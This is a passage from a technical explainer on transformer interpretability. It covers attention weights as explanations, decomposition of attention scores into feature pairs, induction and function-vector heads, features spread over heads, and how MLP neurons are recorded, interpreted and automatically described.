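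Such models exist, however, which supports part of Jain and Wallace's case. On film reviews, one of them scored 0.906, about the same as the original, but its attention was clearly different. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that this should make people more cautious about expecting attention to provide the one true account of a prediction.

The two papers partly answer different questions. The table is good evidence that training puts information about useful words into the attention weights. It doesn't show that a particular prediction depended on a particular attention weight, and Jain and Wallace's substitutions suggest that many predictions did not. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argued that to find out which input words mattered, researchers should use methods designed to measure that, such as gradients or deletion. This seems right for that purpose, although attention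 weights are still useful for studying how information moves inside the model.

### The dispute in large language models

A BiLSTM with one attention layer produces one set of attention weights per text, and the weighted average of its hidden states feeds almost directly into the output. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, each with its own weights at every position, and most of their outputs pass through many later blocks. There is therefore no single heat map to evaluate, and averaging over the heads can hide what each one does.

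In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks before the softmax, in every head of GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two small Llama 3.2 models. The largest constant increased attention to these tokens by 16% to 24% at a distance of five tokens. Retrieval of earlier information did not improve in GPT-2 or the smaller Llama. It may have worsened in the larger Llama, and in OPT the gains and losses roughly cancelled.

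Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes the model's computation rather than controlling how well it retrieves information. Their evidence is limited because they ran the Llama tests with only two random seeds and did not check that attention had changed at the longer distances where they found no effect. Changing all heads in the same way could also help some and disrupt others. The result is evidence against using average attention to measure importance, but not against studying a particular head.

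Weights from individual heads can be more informative. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) introduces a method that uses attention weights to predict the effect of removing part of the input, and learns how much to count each head's weights. Its predictions are about as good as those of methods that need much more computing. The weights thus contain information about which parts of the input matter, but the method needs the results of actual removals to learn which heads to rely on.

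### Splitting a score into pairs of features

To find out why a head attended to a position, one can go back to the score. The score is bilinear, meaning that it is proportional to each of the two normalized residual-stream vectors if the other stays fixed. If both vectors are sums of features, multiplying out the sums gives one term for each pair:

$$s_{t,j} = \sum_i \sum_m a_i\, b_m\, \frac{\phi_i^\top W_Q^\top R_{j-t} W_K\, \phi_m}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

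Here $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ at the query position, $b_m$ is the strength of feature $m$ at the key position, and the fraction is how strongly this head matches the two. Suppose the vector at "is" contains "a capital city comes next" with strength 2 and "present tense" with strength 1, and the vector at "France" contains "country" with strength 3 and "capitalized word" with strength 1:

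| Query feature | Key feature | Match | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city next | Country | 0.5 | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3.0 |
| Capital city next | Capitalized word | 0.1 | 2 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Present tense | Country | −0.2 | 1 × 3 × −0.2 = −0.6 |
| Present tense | Capitalized word | 0 | 0 |
| Total score | | | 2.6 |

This head attends to "France" mainly because the model has to output a capital city and "France" is a country. On a real model, the features usually come from an SAE. The sum also includes constant terms, which *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) writes out in full, and terms for what the SAE fails to reconstruct. Having 50 active features at each position would give 2,500 pairs. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) points out that the score may depend on a balance of many positive and negative pairs, which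 no short rule describes well.

### Yellow and red bananas

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wanted to fill a gap in the company's earlier attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another but treat the attention patterns as fixed. Some later work, such as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), still fixes the patterns because this makes the direct effects exact, although it leaves out any effect a feature has on attention.

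In one test, the model answered "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The researchers expected the model to work out a banana's colour first and then compare that with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

Two groups of heads attended from the colour word to "banana", the first strongly when the colour was right and the second strongly when it was wrong. In the first group, the pair "yellow" and "banana" raised the attention score and the pair "red" and "banana" lowered it, while in the second group these effects were reversed. The first group's outputs led to features for plausible properties and then to "Yes", and the second group's led to features for discordant statements and then to "No".

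To test this account, Kamath and colleagues changed only the queries of these heads in the prompt with "yellow", weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one. The first group then attended less to "banana", the second group attended more, and the answer changed to "No". The same heads also distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". In those sums, a query feature for numbers five apart interacted with the features for 5 and 6.

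Another of their experiments shows why changing one head may have little effect. The model completes a second mention of "Aunt" with "Sally", the name from earlier in the text. To stop this, the researchers had to change between 3% and 10% of all heads. They needed fewer than half as many changes when they froze the other heads' attention patterns. Other heads had apparently been compensating, so a head can contribute to an answer even if removing it doesn't change the answer.

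The method explains scores and not weights. In run 2 of the first table, splitting the score of "of" would give exactly the same terms as in run 1, although its weight has risen from 0.24 to 0.58. One way around this is to split the difference between two scores:

$$s_{t,j} - s_{t,i} = \frac{q_t \cdot (k_j - k_i)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

This difference determines the ratio of the two weights. Computing it requires choosing a comparison, such as one other token or the average of all the others. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) splits this kind of relative attention into terms in Pythia models, and finds that fewer terms generally account for it at the end of training than at the start.

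### Later attempts to explain why a head attends

A score can also be divided up without SAEs. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) start with a property the researcher chooses, such as a category of objects. They average the products of queries and keys that match on the property, then subtract the same average for queries and keys that don't match. The difference indicates the directions in which the head compares that property.

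In Llama 3.1 8B, some heads attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category, such as fruit. Each of five categories was represented by a single direction. Swapping two items' keys only within the space of these five directions moved much, but not all, of the attention from one to the other. The rest presumably depends on features the researchers had not looked for.

For questions such as which box contains the jam, researchers found two properties, the objects' order of appearance and their identity. Swapping both moved most of the attention to a different box. The method can also measure how much of a score remains unexplained, but if the two sets of directions overlap, the split depends on which set the researcher removes first.

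Bushnaq and colleagues divide the query and key matrices themselves into components, so they need neither an SAE nor a property chosen in advance. One query component in their small model responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", but it needs a matching key component to have any effect. One such key component responds to "it", so the two together detect phrases like "it is". The query component also responds strongly in "he is" but usually has no effect there, so recording only the query would not show whether it did. The detector is crude, and a verb often attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

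Sometimes even the attended word doesn't show why a head attended to it. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on Claude 3.5 Haiku, describes a head that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an ordinary phrase, with a weight of 0.87. The pair of features that contributed most to the attention score was an Ivory Coast feature in the query and a Zambia feature in the key. The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had copied Zambia features to "a" from the name of a Zambian charity.

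The head seems to attend to places that don't belong together. In 185 sentences that listed four cities from a country and one from elsewhere, it attended most from the country to the foreign city 98% of the time. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" in the original text, the weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. Substituting other African countries gave a median of 0.27, so much of the fall came from removing Ivory Coast rather than from adding Zambia. They consider this only a partial account of the head, and their method does not show competition between keys.

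They also found that explaining individual scores may not reveal a head's general rule. The model's tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and one head attends from the second part to the first. Judging by the feature pairs, the head seemed to do this for every year from 1000 to 1999. But when they tried different years in a fixed prompt, it attended strongly only up to 1986.

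## Values and head outputs

Researchers find out what information a head moves by recording its value vectors or a quantity the model computes from them. The term "attention output" is used for more than one of these quantities. The table gives the width of each in Llama 3.1 8B.

| Quantity | How the model computes it | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Value vector | $v_j = W_V\tilde{x}_j$, for each token | 128 |
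| Mixed values | $\sum_j A_{t,j}\,v_j$, in each head | 128 |
| Head output | the mixed values times the head's own slice of $W_O$ | 4,096 |
| Attention output | the sum of all 32 head outputs | 4,096 |

Head outputs and attention outputs use the coordinates of the residual stream, so a researcher can compare them with it directly. Values and mixed values use different coordinates. Mixed values are easy to mistake for vectors in the stream's coordinates because software usually joins those of all 32 heads into one vector with 4,096 coordinates, the same number as the stream. The first 128 belong to the first head and have no special relation to the first 128 coordinates of the stream.

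The terminology is confusing. Elhage and colleagues call the mixed values the "result vector". Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) call them $z$, and they record $z$ rather than the attention layer's final output, despite titling their paper *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*.

When four heads share a value vector in grouped-query attention, that vector can affect the residual stream in four different ways, because each head gives it a different weight in its weighted sum of values and multiplies that sum by a different slice of $W_O$.

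### Large weights on small vectors

Suppose a head's values have two coordinates and the stream has three, and the head's slice of $W_O$ turns $(a, b)$ into $(a, 2b, a)$. At "is", the head gives a weight of 0.9 to the marker at the start of the text and 0.1 to "France":

| Token | Weight | Value | Weight × value | After $W_O$ | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 0.9 | (0.1, 0) | (0.09, 0) | (0.09, 0, 0.09) | 0.13 |
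| "France" | 0.1 | (3, 4) | (0.3, 0.4) | (0.3, 0.8, 0.3) | 0.91 |
| Total | 1.0 | | (0.39, 0.4) | (0.39, 0.8, 0.39) | 0.97 |

"France" has a ninth of the start marker's weight but contributes a vector seven times as long. If another head in the layer wrote (−0.3, −0.8, −0.3), it would cancel that vector. The attention output would then be (0.09, 0, 0.09), and a recording of the sum would not show the contribution from "France".

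Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring a token's contribution by the length in the last column:

$$\lVert A_{t,j}\, W_O\, v_j \rVert$$

Kobayashi and colleagues applied this to BERT, an older transformer that reads text in both directions and puts a separator token after each passage. Earlier work had found that BERT's heads attend heavily to the separator, yet changing those attention weights hardly affected BERT's predictions. On 992 pairs of paragraphs from Wikipedia, Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separator contributed little despite its large weights. Separators with larger weights tended to have shorter vectors before weighting (rank correlation −0.69), while ordinary words showed almost no such relationship (−0.06). This supports an earlier suggestion that a head attends to the separator when the head has no useful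 information to add.

BERT also seems to reduce the influence of common words through their values. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors (rank correlation 0.75), but rarity had almost no correlation with attention weight.

In a German-to-English translation model, the researchers matched each English word to the German word that contributed most. In the best layer, measuring contribution by vector length gave an error rate of 25.0%, a modest improvement on the 29.8% from attention weights. A dedicated word-matching program did better, at 21.0%. For most purposes, correcting for vector length probably matters most at a few special tokens, since the typical deviation from a head's average vector length was about 22% over all tokens in BERT.

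Kobayashi and colleagues added up a token's vectors from all the heads in a layer before measuring the length, to account for cancellation between heads. Elhage and colleagues used a simpler measure, the attention weight multiplied by the length of the value vector, which ignores any change in length caused by $W_O$.

### The output-value matrix

Nothing nonlinear happens between $W_V$ and $W_O$, so one can multiply them into a single output-value matrix and write the head output as

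$$h_t = \sum_{j \le t} A_{t,j}\, W_{OV}\,\tilde{x}_j, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

In the example model, $W_{OV}$ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, but its rank is at most 128 because everything the head moves passes through a value vector with 128 coordinates. The head can therefore read from at most 128 independent directions of the stream and write to at most 128, about 3% of the total.

A smaller case makes the limit visible. Let the stream have two coordinates and the values only one, with

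$$W_V = \begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_O = \begin{pmatrix}0\\ 2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{OV} = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 2 & -2\end{pmatrix}$$

The head computes a value of 2 from the vector (3, 1) and writes (0, 4). It computes a value of 0 from (3, 3), so it writes nothing, even with an attention weight of 1. The head can never change the first coordinate of the residual stream.

Two heads with the same attention pattern can move different information. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the heads that attend to recent tokens in their four-layer model. These heads read from directions that overlapped about as much as random directions would, or slightly less. This may be because several heads together can carry more of the previous token's vector than one could. The researchers call the evidence weak.

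The value at a token is also the same for every later position that attends to it. Elhage and colleagues found that this causes errors in one-layer models. If one head makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at", it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. The value at "keep" promotes both words, whichever preposition the head is attending from.

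Many output-value matrices copy, meaning that attending to a token raises that token's own logit. In a one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads did this, according to a rough test based on the eigenvalues of each head's matrix.

### How an induction head works

Copying becomes more useful when the head can find the right token to copy. Suppose a text contains "Mrs Potter" and later another "Mrs", and that each word is one token. An induction head makes "Potter" likelier to come next. The simplest version needs two heads in different layers:

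1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head at "Potter" attends to "Mrs" and adds information about "Mrs" to the stream at "Potter".
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes its query at the second "Mrs" from the current token.
3. Its key at "Potter" comes from what the previous-token head wrote there, so the key represents "Mrs". Query and key match, and the head attends to "Potter".
4. Its value at "Potter" contains the token itself, and $W_O$ writes this in a form that raises the logit of "Potter".

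The key and the value come from the same position but describe different tokens. If $W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$ is the output-value matrix of the previous-token head, then the important term in the attention score is roughly

$$\frac{(W_Q\,x_t)\cdot(W_K\,W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\,x_{j-1})}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

leaving out normalization and rotation. The term compares the current token with the one before position $j$. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because an earlier head's output enters a later head's key.

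The attention pattern alone would not show how an induction head works. GPT-2, whose residual stream contains position information, seems to have a second way of doing induction. A head in an earlier layer, at the second "Mrs", finds the first "Mrs" and copies its position, and the induction head then attends to the token after that position.

### The 2022 evidence, and what came after

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token last time and raise that token's logit. The researchers argued that such heads might account for most in-context learning, which they defined as later tokens in a text being easier to predict than earlier ones. They measured it as the difference in prediction error between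 the 50th and the 500th token.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 models through training and measured how much lower each model's prediction error was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, this difference rose from less than 0.15 nats (a unit of prediction error) to about 0.4 in models with at least two layers, and induction heads appeared in them. One-layer models, where one head cannot use another's output, showed neither change.

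To test the connection, the researchers let each head blend each token's key with the previous token's key. This gives a one-layer model the shifted keys it otherwise lacks, and in-context learning then appeared in it. Deeper models with the same change acquired in-context learning earlier in training. In small models without MLP blocks, removing the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. The researchers had no removal experiments for their large models, so the evidence there was mainly correlational, as they clearly stated.

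"In-context learning" also commonly means learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested both kinds of in-context learning on 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs represent the task to perform, such as giving antonyms.

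Researchers looked for function-vector heads in 12 models by averaging each head's output over prompts that demonstrated a task, inserting this average into prompts with shuffled answers, and measuring how much likelier the correct answer became. In seven of the models, none of the top 2% of heads on this measure were also in the top 2% on induction. But function-vector heads scored higher on induction than most other heads, so removing a set of induction heads could also remove some of the function-vector mechanism.

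When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but kept the top function-vector heads, accuracy on 19 few-example tasks fell little. In models with more than one billion weights, it fell about as much as when random heads were removed. Removing function-vector heads but keeping the top induction heads lowered accuracy much more. On the 2022 measure, removing induction heads had the larger effect in all but the smaller models, although the gap narrowed with size.

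So the two studies conflict less than they seem to. Induction heads are still a well-supported explanation of how models repeat earlier sequences, but they no longer look like the main mechanism for learning a task from examples, at least in models with up to seven billion weights. They may still help function-vector heads form. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had begun as induction heads, and none changed in the opposite direction.

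Some induction heads can match tokens that are similar but not identical. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Luger and colleagues found a head that attended from "gleam", at the end of a line of verse, to the line break after "dream". The query and key matched on the vowel sound, and the head then copied the line break as an ordinary induction head would. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes heads that do induction on abstract patterns and finds that their outputs resemble function vectors. Induction and task representation may therefore overlap.

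### Does one head do one job?

Names such as "induction head" suggest that each head has a single function. *HydraHead* (2026) summarizes the evidence for treating heads as meaningful units. Researchers have found heads that specialize in position, grammar or rare words, and one well-known study used 26 heads in seven classes to explain how GPT-2 small completes a certain kind of sentence.

These studies mostly start from one task, so they would miss whatever else a head does. According to Luger and colleagues, the head that connects "776" to "1" in the year 1776 has at least two more jobs. It connects the parts of long words, such as "ability" to "interpret", and it attends from one line break to an earlier one to help measure the line's width. Its queries, keys and outputs formed a separate cluster for each job. Another head was first noticed for choosing answers to multiple-choice questions.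 On ordinary text, such as dialogue, it copied whatever content the model had marked as relevant, and its activations formed one continuous cloud. The researchers' best guess is that this head has one general job.

Kissane and colleagues inspected all 144 heads in GPT-2 small and estimated that at least 90% had several unrelated roles. They judged each head by the ten learned features most associated with it, so the estimate depends on the quality of those features and on human judgements of whether they were related. *Beyond Components* (2025) reports a similar result for one head, after splitting its weights into perpendicular directions. Some of these directions helped tell entities from actions, while another responded to the start of the sequence.

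A head with several jobs can write each one in a different direction among its 128, so later blocks can tell them apart. A neuron can write along only one direction, so its meanings can be separated only with the help of other neurons. Having several jobs in one head still makes ablation harder to interpret. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that a drop in performance shows that the head matters but not which of its functions the model needed.

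### Features spread over several heads

Several heads could also share a single function. Suppose two heads attend to "France", and one writes (1, 1) while the other writes (1, −1). The layer adds their sum, (2, 0), to the residual stream. This sum may be a clear "European capital" feature, but each head's output also has a second component that cancels in the sum.

*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* shows that training can produce such arrangements. Its transformers, trained on artificial sequences with several independent hidden factors, kept the factors in perpendicular parts of the residual stream. But they did not have to use separate heads for separate factors, because the task constrained only the heads' combined output.

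One way to look for features without assuming that they follow head boundaries is to train an SAE on a whole attention layer. Kissane and colleagues trained theirs on the mixed values of all heads laid end to end. Each learned direction $d_i$ then consists of one piece per head, and the lengths of the pieces give a rough measure of head $k$'s share in feature $i$:

$$\text{share}_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_{m}\lVert d_{i,m}\rVert}$$

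A feature with pieces of length 3, 1 and 0 would belong 75% to the first head and 25% to the second. Multiplying by $W_O$ would mix the pieces together, so the feature could no longer be divided among the heads this way.

In GPT-2 small, between 3 and 21 features were active at a time, depending on the layer, and the researchers could interpret about 80% of a random sample. Replacing a layer's mixed values with the SAE's reconstruction preserved 76% to 99% of the layer's benefit to prediction. Results were weaker for one layer of the larger Gemma-2B, where 90 features were active at a time and 66% were interpretable. In a two-layer model, one feature responded when induction predicted "board", and hundreds of similar features did so for other tokens.

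*Progress on Attention* (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, April 2025) reported preliminary work at Anthropic with a different kind of dictionary, the multitoken transcoder. It computes features at the source token and moves each one to later positions using that feature's own learned combination of the heads' attention patterns. A decoder then predicts the attention output from the features that arrive. In an 18-layer model, the transcoder learned 100,000 features, many with clear attention patterns.

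The researchers then restricted each feature to a single head. The restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy, and it more often attended between apparently unrelated tokens. They took this as moderate evidence that some features are spread across heads. They also trained one SAE on the values of two layers together. It needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs, which they considered significant evidence that some features span layers. The same reduction could occur if both layers carried copies of the same information.

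All this evidence is statistical, based on averages over many features. Writing for the same company a year later, Luger and colleagues still suspected that some features are spread over several heads but knew of no confirmed example in a real language model. The idea is plausible, but nobody has yet traced one such feature through the heads that carry it.

These dictionaries also have a built-in bias, because each feature writes along a single direction. An induction head uses many directions to copy many tokens, so the dictionary splits its behaviour into pieces such as the "board" feature. When Jermyn and colleagues grouped features by the heads that move them, the group sizes varied smoothly, with no clear division between narrow and broad features. The natural unit of attention may therefore sometimes be larger than one dictionary feature and sometimes smaller than one head.

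### Effects that pass through later blocks

A head output is a sum over source tokens, so the recorded vector (0.39, 0.8, 0.39) in the earlier example does not show how much came from "France" and how much from the start marker. Recovering those contributions also requires the attention weights and the values.

Information can also reach a position in two steps. Suppose an early head at "France" gives a weight of 0.8 to "capital", and a later head at "is" gives 0.5 to "France". The two heads together then act like a single head that attends from "is" to "capital" with a weight of

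$$0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$$

and whose output-value matrix is the product of theirs, again leaving out normalization. Elhage and colleagues call this a virtual attention head. The later head may have no attention on "capital" at all. The early head writes its output at "France", so direct logit attribution at "is" does not count it either.

A head's output can also change where later heads attend. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) gives an example from the GPT-2 task with 26 heads, where the model must complete a sentence with the right name. Two heads in layer 9 copy the name to the last position, and a head in layer 10 uses their output in its query. The two layer 9 heads therefore contribute to the answer both directly and by affecting where the layer 10 head attends.

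Direct effects on the logits can be misleadingly small for this reason. Olsson and colleagues found an induction head in layer 7 of a 40-layer model that attended to the matching words in translated sentences. Its prefix-matching score was 0.85 but its copying score was only 0.20, and the researchers guessed that later layers had to process its output further. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) provides a more controlled example, using a two-layer transformer trained to find the right label in its context. Removing the first-layer heads' direct contribution to the output, while holding the second layer's attention weights and values at their original settings, lowered accuracy only from 99.99% to 99.98%. The first-layer heads would seem useless if judged by their direct contribution, but induction in the second layer depends on their output.

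## MLP neurons and what the block writes

The MLP block processes whatever the attention heads have brought to a position. Researchers usually record either its neuron activations or its output.

### One input direction or two

In the older MLP of models such as GPT-2, each neuron has one input vector and one output vector. Leaving out constant terms,

$$n_i = \sigma\big(w_{\text{in}}^{(i)}\cdot\tilde{x}\big), \qquad m = \sum_i n_i\,w_{\text{out}}^{(i)}$$

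where $\sigma$ is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, or a smoother function of similar shape. The activation is large when the normalized stream points along $w_{\text{in}}$, and it is then always positive.

A gated neuron multiplies two readings of the stream:

$$n_i = \text{SiLU}\big(w_{\text{gate}}^{(i)}\cdot\tilde{x}\big)\,\big(w_{\text{up}}^{(i)}\cdot\tilde{x}\big)$$

Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, illustrate this with an imaginary neuron. Its gate vector represents "a verb comes next", and its up vector and output vector both represent the word "review". With some made-up numbers:

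| Gate | Up | SiLU(gate) | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 3.93 | 11.8 |
| 4 | −3 | 3.93 | −11.8 |
| −1 | 3 | −0.27 | −0.8 |
| −8 | 3 | −0.003 | −0.01 |

In the first row, the model is predicting a verb and "review" is a candidate, so the neuron adds more of "review". In the second row, the stream contains the opposite of "review", and the neuron adds more of that. Both activations are strong, but the second is negative, so a researcher who counts a neuron as "on" only when its activation exceeds some positive threshold would miss it. SiLU never goes below about −0.28, so a strong activation nearly always needs a positive gate, and the activation then has the same sign as the other factor.

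The sign of a neuron's activation can only be interpreted together with its output vector. As Gerstner and Schütze point out, reversing both $w_{\text{up}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ changes the sign of every recorded activation but leaves the neuron's behavior the same. The size of an activation is also arbitrary, because multiplying $w_{\text{up}}$ by 10 and dividing $w_{\text{out}}$ by 10 makes the activation ten times larger without changing the neuron's contribution. To compare neurons, one should therefore multiply each activation by the length of the neuron's output vector.

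Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, count each gated neuron as two units, one for positive and one for negative activations. At each token, they treat the 50 or so strongest units in each layer as on.

A neuron's weights alone also show how its output relates to its input. Gerstner and Schütze call a neuron that adds more of what it detects an enrichment neuron, and one that subtracts it a depletion neuron. They measured the cosine similarity between up and output vectors in 12 models, including Llama 3.1 8B. In every model, the median was positive in the early layers and negative in the last ones. Depletion neurons could cause some of the erasure that Patrawala and colleagues found between neighbouring layers. In many neurons, the gate and up vectors are nearly orthogonal but still seem to represent the same concept. Using two directions to detect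 one concept presumably reduces false positives, because an unrelated vector that happens to overlap with one direction will rarely overlap with both.

### Coordinates before and after the down-projection

The nonlinear step gives neurons a privileged basis, because rotating the hidden layer before this step changes what the model computes, even if the rotation is undone afterwards. For example, if two ReLU neurons receive (1, −1), their activations are (1, 0). Rotating the input by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). SiLU and the gating product have the same effect in Llama models.

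The MLP output has no privileged basis, because it shares the coordinates of the residual stream, which one can rotate without changing the model's predictions. The output is also a sum over neurons, so it doesn't show what each one contributed.

Training can still favour particular coordinates in the stream, as the outlier dimensions showed. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) tested 175 concepts and read them from the signs of single coordinates, in both the neurons and the residual stream. These are correlations, and the paper doesn't claim that the neurons put the concepts into the stream.

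### The MLP as a memory

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2021), Geva and colleagues proposed that each neuron stores one memory. The neuron's input vector is a key that matches some pattern in the text, and its output vector is a value that makes certain next words more likely. For example, a key might match phrases about the end of a tournament, and its value might make "final" and "trophy" more likely.

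This correctly describes the equation for $m$, and later work supports part of the interpretation. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) summarizes two supporting findings. Output vectors often promote a small set of related tokens. In Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B, researchers found neurons that each promote a single concept, and removing them made the model worse at producing knowledge about that concept.

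But such neurons are unusual. Avrahamy and colleagues multiplied each neuron's output vector by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token, then measured the kurtosis of those scores. Kurtosis is high when a neuron strongly affects a few tokens and hardly affects the rest. The median single-concept neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama 2, and 95% in OLMo.

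Gating also complicates the key-value account, since a gated neuron has two keys and can subtract its value as well as add it. Enrichment and depletion neurons mostly adjust something already in the residual stream, which is not much like retrieving a memory. The key-value account still works for some neurons, but it is too simple as a general theory of what MLPs do.

### Recording neurons over large corpora

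To find out what neurons respond to, researchers run a model on millions of tokens and record when each neuron activates. Voita and colleagues did this for Meta's OPT models, which use ReLU, in *Neurons in Large Language Models: Dead, N-gram, Positional*. In some early layers of the model with 66 billion weights, more than 70% of neurons were dead, meaning they never activated on a large, varied corpus. Many of the others responded to particular tokens or short phrases, and some responded to a token's position regardless of the text. Some of the token detectors also wrote vectors that, according to Gerstner and Schütze, suppress repetition.

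The term "dead neuron" has an exact meaning only with ReLU, which outputs true zeros. A SwiGLU activation is almost never exactly zero, so the number of dead neurons in a Llama model depends on the threshold chosen for treating an activation as zero.

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds. Over 100 million tokens, only 1% to 5% of neurons had a close counterpart in the other models. One might expect a neuron to recur if its role is useful for predicting text in general, and those that did recur were often easy to interpret. Avrahamy and colleagues report that a group of neurons affecting small sets of tokens is concentrated in the middle and late layers. A few neurons act mainly through the normalization scale or write extreme values into the residual stream.

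Most neurons don't fit neatly into any of these classes. For a prompt asking for the translation of the Russian word for "red", Shabalin and Piotrowski found three active neurons in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, all polysemantic.

Neurons can look more specific than they are when used as classifiers. The same researchers tested whether single neurons could identify 1,500 two-word phrases. The best neuron for each phrase distinguished texts that contained it from texts that didn't with an average AUC of 0.988 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). But in the text that most strongly activated each chosen neuron, the phrase almost never appeared at the point of activation. The neurons had responded to something else that helped separate the two sets of texts. Features from a transcoder, a learned replacement for the MLP, passed the same check for 75.6% of phrases.

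### What the top examples leave out

The usual way to interpret a neuron is to read the 20 or so texts that activate it most. Suppose a neuron reaches 10 on 50 passages about chess and 4 on 5,000 passages about Spain. All the top examples are about chess, although the passages about Spain account for 20,000 of the neuron's total activation of 20,500. Ablating the neuron would probably affect predictions about Spain most, and a researcher who had read only the top examples would not know why. For a gated neuron, a list of the highest values also leaves out every strong negative activation.

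Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how much this matters by testing how easily the examples for different units could be told apart. Neurons in Gemma 3 4B scored about as well as transcoder features when the test used only top-activating examples, but their scores fell noticeably more than the features' scores when it used examples from the whole range of activation. The weaker activations often formed several groups that each made sense, so they were not just noise.

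*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) found that a neuron could appear to represent one simple concept in one dataset and a different one in another, so the choice of corpus matters too. It would be safer to sample examples from more than one corpus, at several levels of activation, and separately for positive and negative activations.

### Automatic descriptions

No one can read examples for hundreds of thousands of neurons, so researchers have language models describe them. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), OpenAI gave GPT-4 texts with a neuron's activations and asked for a short description of the neuron. OpenAI then gave a simulator, also GPT-4, only the description and a new text, and had it estimate the activation at each token. The description's score was the correlation between the estimated and real activations.

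For example, suppose a neuron's real activations on "the", "ruined", "castle" and "walls" are 0, 0, 8 and 1. From the description "castles", the simulator might predict 0, 0, 10 and 0, which gives a score of 0.99. From "medieval ruins", it might predict 0, 10, 10 and 0, which gives a score of 0.52. Because the score is a correlation, it can be high even if all the predictions are too large, as long as they follow the right pattern.

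OpenAI applied the method to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, and just over 1,000 had a description that scored at least 0.8. The low yield may be due to polysemantic neurons, weak descriptions or a poor simulator, and the score alone doesn't show which. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), the lab Transluce trained smaller models to write the descriptions and simulate the neurons, and described every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B. For each neuron, Transluce generated several candidate descriptions and kept the one with the best simulation score.

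A high simulation score shows that a description predicts when a neuron activates. It doesn't show what the neuron contributes to the output. Avrahamy and colleagues start from the weights instead, with a method called ROTATE:

1. Take one of the neuron's weight vectors, $w$, and compute its score for every vocabulary entry.
2. Search for a vector close to $w$ in direction whose scores have a higher kurtosis, so that it affects fewer tokens more strongly. They call this vector a vocabulary channel.
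3. Mask the tokens that contributed most to the kurtosis, and search again. Fifty rounds per vector usually capture most of $w$.

The method finds the channels without any text, though the researchers used activating texts to describe them. They tested each description by having a language model write 40 examples that matched it and 40 that didn't. They counted a channel as faithful if the matching examples activated the neuron significantly more strongly than the others. In layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, the channels scored 0.71, compared with 0.49 for the better of two SAE-based methods and 0.25 for random channels. The margins were smaller in Gemma 2 2B.

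Summaries of a neuron's channels also won two to three times as many head-to-head comparisons as descriptions based on top-activating texts, including Transluce's. This is good evidence that those texts miss part of what neurons do. However, the main tests covered 100 neurons in each of two layers per model, and the researchers chose layers whose weights line up well with the vocabulary, so the channels may be less informative in other layers.

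### Replacing the MLP with a transcoder

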